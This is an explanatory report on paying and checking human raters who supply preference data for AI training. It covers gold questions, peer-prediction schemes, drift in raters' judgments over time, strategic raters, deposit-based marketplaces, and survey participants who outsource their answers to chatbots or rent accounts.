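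Noise in the check also makes careful raters' pay uncertain. In both tests, at least one careful rater in eight misses the bonus through bad luck. People generally dislike that risk, so the buyer has to offer higher pay on average to keep them. If raters didn't mind the risk, a single gold question with a large enough bonus would be sufficient.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) mainly study how fast this cost falls as the buyer checks more items. In an ordinary statistical test, which treats the rater's effort as fixed, the chance of error falls very quickly. If checking 50 items left a 5% chance of misjudging a rater, checking 200 would leave about 0.0006%. But a rater who knows that the test is accurate can put in less effort.

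On a hypothetical test of 1,000 gold questions with a pass mark of 80%, a fully attentive rater who is right 85% of the time almost always passes. A rater who pays attention to only 93% of the items is right 82.5% of the time and still passes about 98% of the time. Saving 7% of the effort for a 2% risk of failing is worthwhile for the rater. The longer the test, the closer a rater's accuracy can safely fall to the pass mark, where luck matters again. To restore the original effort, the buyer has to raise the pass mark towards the accuracy of a fully attentive rater, which also makes passing depend more on luck.

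Liu, Cai and colleagues work out the consequence for a buyer that pays a fixed bonus for passing. They measure the buyer's loss against an ideal in which it could see effort directly, and prove that the loss shrinks in proportion to

1 / √(n × log n)

where n is the number of items checked. They also show that there are cases in which no pass-or-fail bonus can hold raters to the ideal effort with less randomness in who gets paid. Going from 50 checked items to 200 cuts the loss by a factor of only about 2.3. The theorem concerns how the loss shrinks, so it doesn't give a lab the loss in dollars, but it does suggest that the first few dozen checks are worth much more than the next few hundred.

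A buyer could instead pay a small sum for each gold question answered correctly. The loss then falls in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter. Liu, Cai and colleagues still see an advantage in the pass-or-fail bonus because it lets the buyer determine how much effort raters settle on, which paying per question does not guarantee.

### Choosing the test questions

The same theory implies that a gold question should have a highly certain answer, since a rater's answer to a close call is weak evidence of whether they were paying attention. It also implies that gold questions should look like all the others, or raters will be careful only on those.

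To find such questions cheaply, Liu, Cai and colleagues run an existing reward model over the unlabeled pairs and select those with the highest model confidence. They tested this on six public datasets. On most of them, the model's choice matched the recorded one in more than 90% of the top tenth of pairs by confidence. They suggest that people then review the selected pairs.

In their experiment, 90 people recruited on Prolific judged which of two answers was safer. Each person saw nine pairs, including two gold questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both gold questions right. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which answer to select for the bonus, a common attention check in surveys.

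| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: raters who got both gold questions right | Raters who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated good raters from bad ones more sharply, as the theory predicts, but the differences are small. A gap of 11 percentage points on seven pairs is less than one extra mistake per rater, and someone clicking at random would get both gold questions right a quarter of the time. For real projects, Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

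The experiment also can't establish whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it and there was no comparison group without it. It does provide evidence about which questions catch careless raters.

Letting a reward model choose the questions also means that raters earn their bonus by agreeing with an older model where that model is most confident. This is harmless if the aim is to check attention on easy pairs. But if the older model is confidently biased, for example towards refusing any question about drugs, the new raters will lose money for correcting it unless a human reviewer spots the problem first.

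### Paying raters for matching each other

Peer prediction is an attempt to do without gold questions. It bases each worker's pay on both their own labels and other workers' labels, according to *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, a review of crowdsourcing in machine learning.

Paying raters simply for agreeing doesn't work, because two raters who always answer "A" would collect the maximum. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed that the buyer instead treat each rater's report as a forecast of another rater's report, and pay according to its accuracy. If one person finds a reply offensive, the next person is somewhat more likely to find it offensive too, and the buyer calculates by how much. Under this rule, a rater whose colleagues are honest does best by being honest as well. But the buyer must know in advance how strongly one person's opinion predicts another's.

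Drazen Prelec had already found a way around that requirement in 2004, with a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how many others will choose each option. The payment favours answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If raters expect 20% of the group to choose B and 30% do, choosing B scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41, while choosing A scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do. Each rater should therefore expect their true opinion to be the one the group is most likely to underestimate, which makes it the best one to report. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

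Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a simpler scheme in 2013. Two raters judge some items in common and some items that the other never sees. Their score is:

score = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

The second term measures how often one rater's answer to one item matches the other rater's answer to an unrelated item. Such matches can come only from habit, so subtracting the term removes the reward for it. The table gives the score in percentage points, assuming that a careful rater picks the better answer 85% of the time, raters make mistakes independently, and the better answer is equally likely to be A or B.

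| What the two raters do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read everything carefully | 74.5% | 50% | 24.5 |
| One is careful, the other guesses on half the items | 62.25% | 50% | 12.25 |
| One is careful, the other always answers "A" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always answer "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both always choose the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 50 |

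The results in the first four rows are what a buyer would want. A rater who always answers "A" earns nothing, even if the other rater does the same, and a rater who halves their attention halves their score.

The last row shows how raters can exploit the scheme by judging only by length. If the longer answer is as likely to be A as B, two raters who do this always agree on shared items and agree only by chance on different ones. They earn twice as much as honest raters without reading the answers. Any other visible cue, such as bullet points or a polite opening, works equally well, and the raters don't have to conspire. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest effort pays best, but they assume that raters learn nothing useful about an item without effort. That assumption fails here because raters can see at a glance which of two chatbot answers is longer.

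Honest raters can also score badly. On the 60–40 close calls from the previous section, two fully attentive raters agree 52% of the time and score 2 points, compared with 24.5 in the first row, so the buyer would need to pay about twelve times as much per point to make careful reading worthwhile. A rater whose community disagrees with most other raters can get a negative score for telling the truth. Peer prediction therefore seems better suited to questions with an answer that careful people tend to find than to measuring a divided public's values.

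Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 incentive schemes among workers on Mechanical Turk, and Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) quotes their summary. Workers in the control group got an average of 2.08 answers right. The truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers worked best, each raising that average by almost half an answer. Purely social or psychological incentives had no measurable effect. Performance bonuses were about three cents, so money may not fully explain the gains. Both of the best schemes prompt workers to think about what others will answer, which may have been enough to make them consider their own answers more carefully. Because the questions had correct answers, the experiment didn't test whether the serum draws out honest opinions about taste or values.

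### When raters check an AI's work

On many projects, the annotation software shows the rater an AI model's suggestion to confirm or correct. This saves time, but it makes careful work much harder to reward.

Suppose checking a suggestion properly takes $0.10 worth of effort and the AI is wrong at a rate e. A rater who checks everything finds one error per 1/e items on average, so a bonus for each error caught must be at least $0.10/e to cover the effort. That is $1 if the AI errs 10% of the time, $10 at 1% and $100 at 0.1%.

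If the buyer could recognise every caught error, it would pay the $10 bonus on only one item in a hundred, an average of $0.10 per item. (Raters who dislike risk would want a higher average, because the bonus is rare.) But a buyer that pays for accuracy rewards every correct answer, including the 99% that the AI got right by itself. To make checking worthwhile, the buyer has to pay $10 for every correct item, and a rater who accepts every suggestion without looking still collects an average of $9.90 per item.

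Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. They find that an organization may rationally limit its use of a better AI system, forgo human checks and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. They see more promise in AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses across tasks, since people can then focus on the tasks where mistakes are likely.

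Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem extends beyond simple bonuses to any payment rule that depends only on how many answers are correct and pays more for greater accuracy. Such rules include spot checks, gold questions on which the AI errs at its usual rate, and pay for agreeing with other raters. Under all of them, the payment needed to keep raters working rises without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

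How fast the cost rises depends on the payment rule. If raters don't mind risk and receive a fixed sum for each correct answer, the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/e, so it rises at least a hundredfold when errors fall from 10% to 0.1%. For more elaborate rules, Yin and colleagues prove only that the cost grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/e, which triples over the same range. A more elaborate contract might therefore make the cost rise much more slowly, but they don't show that any contract achieves logarithmic growth.

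The proposed remedy is to plant wrong suggestions in a small random share of items and pay raters a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of items contain planted errors, a $2 bonus covers, on average, the $0.10 cost of checking each item, whether the AI's own error rate is 1% or 0.001%. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans.

The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes. Otherwise, raters who learn to look for them may still miss the real ones. A developer can create errors by altering good suggestions, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce unrealistic mistakes. It can also reuse mistakes that raters caught in the past. These are realistic, but the supply is limited, and a newer model may fail in other ways.

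Yin and colleagues tested the method on survey and protein data, combining it with a rule for choosing which items to send to people. The combination achieved the same statistical precision as the alternatives for roughly 70–80% less money. No human raters took part, and the researchers assumed that everyone's effort responds to pay according to a formula, so the savings are a forecast that still needs a trial with people.

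Safety work has the same problem even without AI suggestions. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, a rater who marks everything "safe" is 99.9% accurate, so paying for accuracy hardly rewards reading the answers. Planting dangerous answers would help here too, but planted errors would do little for close preference comparisons, because a developer can't plant an error where there is no correct answer.

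### Raters who want to steer the model

All of these schemes assume that raters want as much money as possible for as little effort as possible, but some may care more about how the model behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to pull the finished model towards their own views.

Raters can easily exploit averaging by exaggerating. Say five raters think that a medical answer should contain 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 sentences of warnings. If all are honest and the developer takes the average, the model will give 5. If the fifth rater claims to want 17, the average becomes 7, which is what that rater wanted. The median, or middle value, is 5 in both cases.

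Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. For one method, they construct a case in which a single dishonest rater makes the result almost as bad as possible. The rater disagrees with everyone else and claims a strong preference about a feature nobody cares about, which gives them great influence over the outcome.

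The researchers prove that a method no rater can gain by deceiving delivers, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the achievable benefit, where k is the number of raters. For a team of 40, about the size of the one behind InstructGPT, that is 2.5%. The worst case involves raters whose wishes directly conflict, so a team that mostly agrees could do far better. The proof treats raters as voters and builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections. Under that theorem, a voting rule that no one can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

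They then propose a nearly cheat-proof method, which estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median on each feature of the model's behaviour, and chooses cautiously where there is little data. Raters gain less from lying as each one supplies more comparisons, and the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The method escapes the earlier proof only by assuming that the developer can adjust every feature independently. Real features often conflict. For example, an answer can't be both as short and as thorough as possible. The method also needs many comparisons from each person, which are hard to get on a crowd platform where many people do a few tasks and leave.

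For ordinary paid feedback, laziness is probably a bigger worry than deliberate manipulation. A worker on a codenamed project, one of thousands, has little idea which model the answers will shape and little influence over it. Manipulation is a greater danger when a lab relies on a few dozen experts, or on people who volunteer because they have strong views. Bonuses would do little to prevent it, because a rater with an agenda can answer every gold question honestly, collect the bonus and misreport only on the contested items.

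### Deposits and penalties

A more drastic idea is to make raters put down a deposit that they can lose for bad work. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a marketplace of this kind with no central owner, run by software on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A buyer posts a request and puts up money in digital tokens. Three to five raters label each item, and each commits to an answer before seeing anyone else's. AI models then check the labels for consistency, and gold questions test the raters' accuracy. Good raters get paid, and bad ones lose some of their deposit and reputation.

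The paper gives a numerical example for the human auditors who check AI reasoning on the same network. A vote that matches the consensus earns 6 tokens. One that doesn't match carries up to a 50% chance of losing 8 tokens. An honest auditor who is right 70% of the time can expect:

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0 tokens per vote

An auditor who always votes wrongly can expect to lose 4. Huang and colleagues prove that under conditions like these, honest auditors are almost certain to end the day with a profit and malicious ones with a loss.

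But their malicious auditor always votes wrongly, whereas the most common problem in paid feedback is carelessness. On a two-way vote, an auditor who flips a coin matches the consensus half the time and can expect to earn 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 1 token per vote for no work. If careful checking takes more than 2 tokens' worth of effort, the auditor is better off flipping a coin.

Raising the penalty to 12 tokens cuts the coin-flipper's expected profit to zero and leaves the honest auditor with 2.4. But an honest person who matches the consensus only 40% of the time now loses 1.2 tokens per vote on average. On questions of values, that person may simply belong to a minority, and the scheme would penalize them for voting honestly. Deposits also exclude people who can't afford to risk money, which matters if a lab wants a wide range of raters.

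The annotation marketplace is still only a design. Huang and colleagues list experiments, including a study with 30 people, but these concern auditing AI reasoning, where judgments are usually either right or wrong. A trial for preference data would need to show that deposits discourage half-attentive raters without driving away honest ones who disagree with the majority.

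## Do raters judge the same way from one month to the next?

A rater who earns every bonus in January may apply a different standard by June. Suppose a vendor shows its raters the same set of answer pairs in both months, and the answers in each pair are equal in quality but different in length. Raters pick the longer answer 55% of the time in January and 65% of the time in June. Rater drift, meaning a change in people's standards, is the obvious explanation for the increase, but other causes are possible.

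| What happened | Why the share might rise | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Raters wavered | Luck, if there were few pairs | The same people switch in both directions |
| Raters' standards moved | Tired people use length as a shortcut, or people learn that reviewers approve long answers | The same people switch mostly one way, under the same instructions |
| The pool changed | People who liked short answers left | Those who stayed answer as they did before |
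| The instructions changed | The lab began asking for thorough answers | The shift starts with the new instructions |

A new model causes similar confusion if the lab compares ratings of fresh pairs instead of old ones, because the longer answers may have improved even if the raters' standards haven't changed.

Turnover is especially easy to mistake for drift. If half the raters pick the longer answer 45% of the time and the other half pick it 65% of the time, the average is 55%. Once everyone in the first half has left, the average is 65%, even though no rater has changed how they judge. Retraining the remaining raters wouldn't restore the old average for long if the next recruits have different tastes again. After reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten people from annotation teams, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make the general point in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that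 problems which look alike in the finished labels often need different changes to the process.

### What a reward model learns from the shift

The Bradley-Terry formula works in log-odds, so it is natural to measure the shift that way. A 55% share has log-odds of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, and a 65% share has ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. The difference is 0.42, enough to turn a 50–50 choice into 60–40.

In the simple reward model that Liu and colleagues describe, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Training the model amounts to a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting two-way outcomes, on the differences in features between the two answers being compared. If one feature records which answer is longer, a model trained on the month-one choices gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.20 points, and one trained on the month-six choices gives it 0.62. If the lab pools equal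 amounts of data from both months, the bonus is about 0.41, which doesn't match the raters' standard in either month.

The bonus for length can reverse a ranking. Suppose raters would prefer a short answer to a longer one 60% of the time if length didn't sway them, which is an advantage of 0.41 points. The short answer still wins 55% of the time with the month-one bonus, but only 45% with the month-six bonus, so the developer trains the chatbot to write the longer one.

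The problem is worse if the reward model learns a bonus per word. Suppose the longer answers in the data were about 100 words longer, and the model learns to add 0.62 points per 100 words. An answer with 300 extra words then gains 1.86 points, as much as a quality advantage that would win 86% of comparisons, although no rater ever compared answers that far apart in length.

A lab can check whether raters' standards change over time only if it stores the date, an anonymous rater ID and the version of the instructions with each comparison, because the choice alone doesn't show which standard the rater applied.

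### What exam boards have measured

Exam boards have studied drift for decades, since a candidate's grade shouldn't depend on the day someone marked the essay. Their usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model:

log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring marks = candidate's ability − task difficulty − marker's severity − difficulty of that step on the mark scale

If a marker's severity rises by 0.42, an essay that had a 50% chance of getting the higher mark now has a 40% chance. To look for drift, researchers estimate severity separately for each day or week. They also need something that stays fixed between periods, such as old essays that markers score again, called anchor items. Unlike a gold question, an anchor item needs no right answer, because researchers compare the new marks with the old ones.

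In 2000 Peter Congdon and Joy McQueen reported on 16 markers who scored the writing of 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days, then re-marked the first day's work at the end. Ten of the 16 were significantly harsher or more lenient at the end than at the start. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) found that some markers of the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature changed in accuracy as scoring progressed, while others began to use the mark scale differently. Markers seem no more consistent over longer periods. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found individual markers too unstable for one year's results to easily predict the next year's. Past data also became less useful as the group of markers changed.

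Yet these individual changes may hardly affect the final scores. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* covers three rounds of exams between 2016 and 2018. Mathematics marking stayed fairly stable, markers became slightly harsher on short English answers, and essay marking became harsher on some traits and more lenient on others. The cumulative effect was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. The company is paid to score exams, so it has an interest in this result, but the result is believable because changes in different directions largely cancel out.

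Adding more raters doesn't help when their judgments all drift in the same direction. If everyone on a project learns that reviewers approve long answers, for example, a larger group will have the same bias.

Drift in one person is also hard to detect, because it takes many judgments from that person. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford tested their procedures on simulated data in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, and had a better than even chance of detecting practice or fatigue only when the effect was very large. In the length example, a vendor needs about 370 judgments in each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 65%. A pool of 100 raters can supply them by judging four old pairs each, but a single rater would have to judge all 370.

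### Retests of people who label data

Researchers have measured raters' consistency over time far less often in AI data. According to Harvey and colleagues, only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research measured whether raters agreed with their own earlier answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. But nobody appears to have published a study that follows the same paid raters for months as they judge the same chatbot answers.

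The closest evidence is a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). People on Prolific compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, where one answer drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then kept only the strong preferences for their reward model, which were 291 of the 673 pairs with a clear winner. With so few repeats, the 68% has a margin of error of at least ten points either way, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

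Even so, the result is a problem for the self-consistency check. Liu, Wang and colleagues used a figure of 2% for how often an attentive rater's second answer is a fresh guess. If all ten raters were fully attentive, their 68% repeat rate implies that 64% of their second answers were fresh guesses. A buyer who trusted the 2% figure would conclude that the raters had ignored nearly two-thirds of the items. The true gap is probably smaller, because raters could also answer "about the same", and a move from a slight preference to a tie counted as a mismatch.

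How consistent raters are over time depends a lot on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Interpretation was much less stable in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), which tracked one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven labels. The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The episode boundaries matched reasonably well, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29. One person reading myths is very different from a pool of people rating chatbots, but the expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity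 with them can't explain the low agreement.

Drift can look like improvement. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rescored texts for subjectivity, including many on which their first scores had differed widely. Their first scores for these texts barely correlated with each other. The second time, the correlation was 0.678, higher than either person's correlation with their own earlier scores. A vendor could advertise the increased agreement as better quality, but a lab that trained on both rounds would be mixing two standards. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels for the same texts before and after the main job and treats the change as growing competence. That may well be right for a skill such as spotting manipulation techniques. For matters of taste, it's hard to tell whether raters' judgment has improved or they have only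 come to agree more.

Labs collect preferences in repeated rounds. Anthropic's 2022 assistant project, for example, updated its models roughly weekly and gathered new comparisons as it went. But the answers changed with each round, so a trend could come from the new answers or from a shift in how raters judged. To tell which, the lab would need to include some old pairs in every new round.

### When there may be no settled preference

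Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some raters change their answers because they have no settled view. The researchers sort responses into four types. A genuine preference may still change if the rater hasn't thought the matter through. A constructed preference is formed on the spot but carries some information. A non-attitude reflects no preference at all, and the researchers would discard it or give it less weight. A measurement artifact comes from confusion about the task.

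They propose four tests to tell these apart: show the item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the answers, and ask about other items that involve the same value. Few datasets allow all four tests, so they run the ones they can on two existing datasets.

The first is PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' answers. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items, each pair scored by one person, 136 (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In 44 of those, the prompt, answer and model were the same. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine but unsettled. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

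The classification depends on the researchers' judgment of what a person could plausibly care about. They also picked the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the breakdown can't show how common non-attitudes are. PRISM's participants scored several models' opening replies side by side, so a greeting may have scored only 10 because another was warmer.

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average rating was 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other.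 A lab that rewords its test items halfway through a project could mistake a similar shift for a change in the raters.

PluriHarms also supplied the ratings for Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that removing inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts. They grouped prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. They counted people above the median on this measure as inconsistent. Nobody rated a prompt twice for this analysis.

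This measure can penalize careful raters. For example, a rater who gives every prompt about children 90 and every prompt about finance 30, whatever it asks, would have no variation within themes and get a perfect score for consistency. A rater who gives the mild prompts in both themes 20 and the dangerous ones 90 would vary as much within themes as across them, which the researchers read as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at graded levels of harm, so a good rater's scores should vary within a theme.

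The 18.6% is also probably too high. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at a time and compared their majority verdicts with those from the full pool. Verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but that would combine the effects of opposite filters. The 13.2-point shift in average ratings is the gap between the two halves, so dropping the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by about half that. Verdicts also change easily in this dataset because 64% of its prompts come from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

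Inconsistent raters gave clearly lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), so removing them raises the average harm rating. A vendor could not easily screen them out at recruitment, because age, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

One objection to filtering is that it may remove real ambivalence, along with any minority views. Suppose half the raters always choose answer A, and the other half are torn and choose it half the time. Then 75% of choices favour A, and the reward model learns to score A 1.1 points above the other answer. If the vendor removes the torn raters, every remaining choice favours A, and the model learns that raters always prefer it. Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept this objection. They agree that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, and they leave open whether filtering improves the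 reward model.

Retesting raters on easy items can distinguish those who are torn from those who click at random, but retesting them on close calls can't. A rater who changes their mind about whether an obviously broken answer is good probably wasn't reading, so there is a good case for removing them. The case for removing a rater who wavers only on contested questions is poor, because they may be reporting their view accurately. An "unsure" button, which Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend, would let raters say when they are torn.

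### What stability costs

The cheapest way to check a rater's consistency is to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that this adds 5–10% to the cost. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 job. Adding reworded items brings the extra cost to 15–25%. Research-grade checks, which include retesting 20–30% of items after a week or two, add 50% or more. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but even with 20, the consistency estimate for a rater who gives the same answer 70% of the time could be off by 20 percentage points either way.

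Retests can also cause some of the problems they are meant to detect. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that they lengthen the job, so raters may tire, become careless and lower their standards. Transitivity, the alternative in the title, needs no repeats. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. But like the self-consistency check, this test can't catch a rater who always picks the longest answer.

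Anchor items detect drift but don't correct it. A vendor can recalibrate its raters by having them discuss sample pairs, which takes up 2.5% of paid time if they spend one hour of a forty-hour week on it. This changes only future judgments. To bring old data to the new standard, the lab has to pay for new labels or adjust the existing ones statistically. In exam research, according to *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003), neither modelling raters' biases nor treating each rating as valid had been very successful in practice. A lab also has to decide which month's standard it wants. It could subtract the 0.42 shift towards long answers, but the raters in month six may have learned to value detail that they used to skim.

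Stable staffing makes all these checks easier, but it is probably the most expensive measure. If a quarter of a 100-person pool leaves each month, only 18 of the original raters remain after six months to judge the old pairs again. At 10% a month, 53 remain. Keeping raters between contracts means paying them for idle time. Paying 40 full-time raters half of a $20 hourly wage through a one-month gap costs about $64,000, which would buy 128,000 comparisons at $0.50 each. That is a big risk for a vendor whose client can leave on fifteen days' notice, so a lab that wants the same raters next year will probably have to pay the retainer itself or hire them directly.

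## How much of the feedback is faked or written by AI?

Gold questions, bonuses and retests work only if the person being paid does the judging, but sometimes someone else or a chatbot does it. Two research teams working on Prolific in 2025 flagged about 3% and 9% of participants for probably outsourcing their written answers. In a comparison of ten platforms in early 2026, fully automated participants made up 1% or less on every platform except Mechanical Turk. Nobody appears to have published a rate for paid AI training. The evidence there comes from contractors' reports, internal documents and an active black market in worker accounts.

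### What cheats gain and what they get past

| Kind of cheating | What the cheat gains | What it gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | Time | Agreement rates on close calls, where honest raters also disagree |
| Scripts that fill in answers | Pay for many tasks at almost no cost | Weak sign-up checks |
| One person with many accounts | Several people's share of the work | Majority votes, because the accounts can back each other up |
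| A rented account or false location | Access to better-paid work | One-off identity checks, because the real owner passes them |
| Handing the task to a chatbot | Less effort, and often better-looking work | Gold questions, attention checks and agreement rates |
| Deliberate sabotage | No money, perhaps some satisfaction | Identity checks, because the rater is who they claim to be |

People rent accounts because vendors pay different rates in different countries. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts on Scale AI's Outlier, Prolific and other platforms. Typically an account holder in Europe or North America lets someone in a poorer country do the work, and they split the pay. When the reporters offered 40% of the earnings, one worker in Kenya said the Canadian owner of another account gave him half.

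The size of this trade is hard to judge from its advertising. One seller claimed to set up ten accounts a day, but the reporters paid another $100 for an account that never arrived, so some sellers are only cheating buyers. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to accounts. Business Insider also obtained internal documents showing that Scale AI had fought duplicate accounts and false locations for years. Futurism reported that spammers overran the company's work for Google. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check before starting and that it investigates suspicious accounts.

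A rented account can still produce good data, depending on the task. A capable mathematician in Nairobi using a Canadian's account may give a lab the correct solutions it wants. But if the lab is asking what Canadians find offensive, it will get a Kenyan's opinions labelled as Canadian. Scale AI has responded to cheating partly by barring users in some countries from projects, which also excludes honest raters in those countries.

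### What researchers have counted

Most measurements come from surveys, and researchers have counted different things. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated how many Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise a text. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and flagged anyone who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted in every written answer, or admitted using AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the keys people pressed with the answers they submitted. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* and *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* both looked for agents, meaning software that completes a whole survey by itself, but used different tests.

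| Study | Date and platform | Participants | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Published 2023, Mechanical Turk | Crowd workers | Chatbot help with a summary | 33–46% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025, Prolific | 50 | Pasted answers or admitted AI use | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025, Mechanical Turk | 49 | Pasted answers or admitted AI use | 83.7% |
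| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | May–July 2025, Prolific | 928 | Answers the person could not have typed | About 9% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Early 2026, ten platforms | 5,200 | Agents and scripts | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, 1% or less elsewhere |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Seven platforms | Online survey-takers | Failing tests meant to expose agents | 6–41% |

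The 8% is four people out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Xu and Malkin also ran two other groups of 50 on Prolific. They flagged one person in a group that took a longer survey and nobody in a group they had asked not to use AI. Across all three groups, they flagged five people out of 150, or 3.3%.

The gap between Mechanical Turk and Prolific is far too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so the 49 accounts may belong to fewer than 49 independent people. No Prolific participants had related addresses. Everyone in the experiment had an approval rating above 98%, so a good rating on Mechanical Turk gave the buyer almost no protection. The closure of Mechanical Turk removes the worst case, but its users can sign up elsewhere.

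Chatbot use also depends on whether people have to write or click. A chatbot saves the most effort on written answers, and all the high figures for chatbot help come from tasks that involve writing. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67.4% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though every chatbot the researchers tried got it right. Many of the suspected users probably pasted in the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. In paid AI training, this would make rubrics and example answers more tempting to outsource than preference comparisons. But a rater who does ask a chatbot which of two answers is better leaves no pasted text to detect.

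Some of the most alarming figures measure how many people have ever used AI, or how many copy and paste text, rather than the share of answers written by AI. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of around 800 Prolific participants in which about a third said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions at some point, and fewer than 10% did so very often. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 45% of participants copied or pasted text, but people do this for many reasons. In Xu and Malkin's data, 31% copied or pasted at least once, but only 23% met the criteria for suspected AI use.

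*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) avoids much of this guesswork by linking ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users to the same people's Prolific submissions. AI help was rare, a few people accounted for much of it, and clients routinely approved the work. The true rate could be higher, because the method misses use of other chatbots and people who often submit AI-assisted work may be less willing to donate their chat histories.

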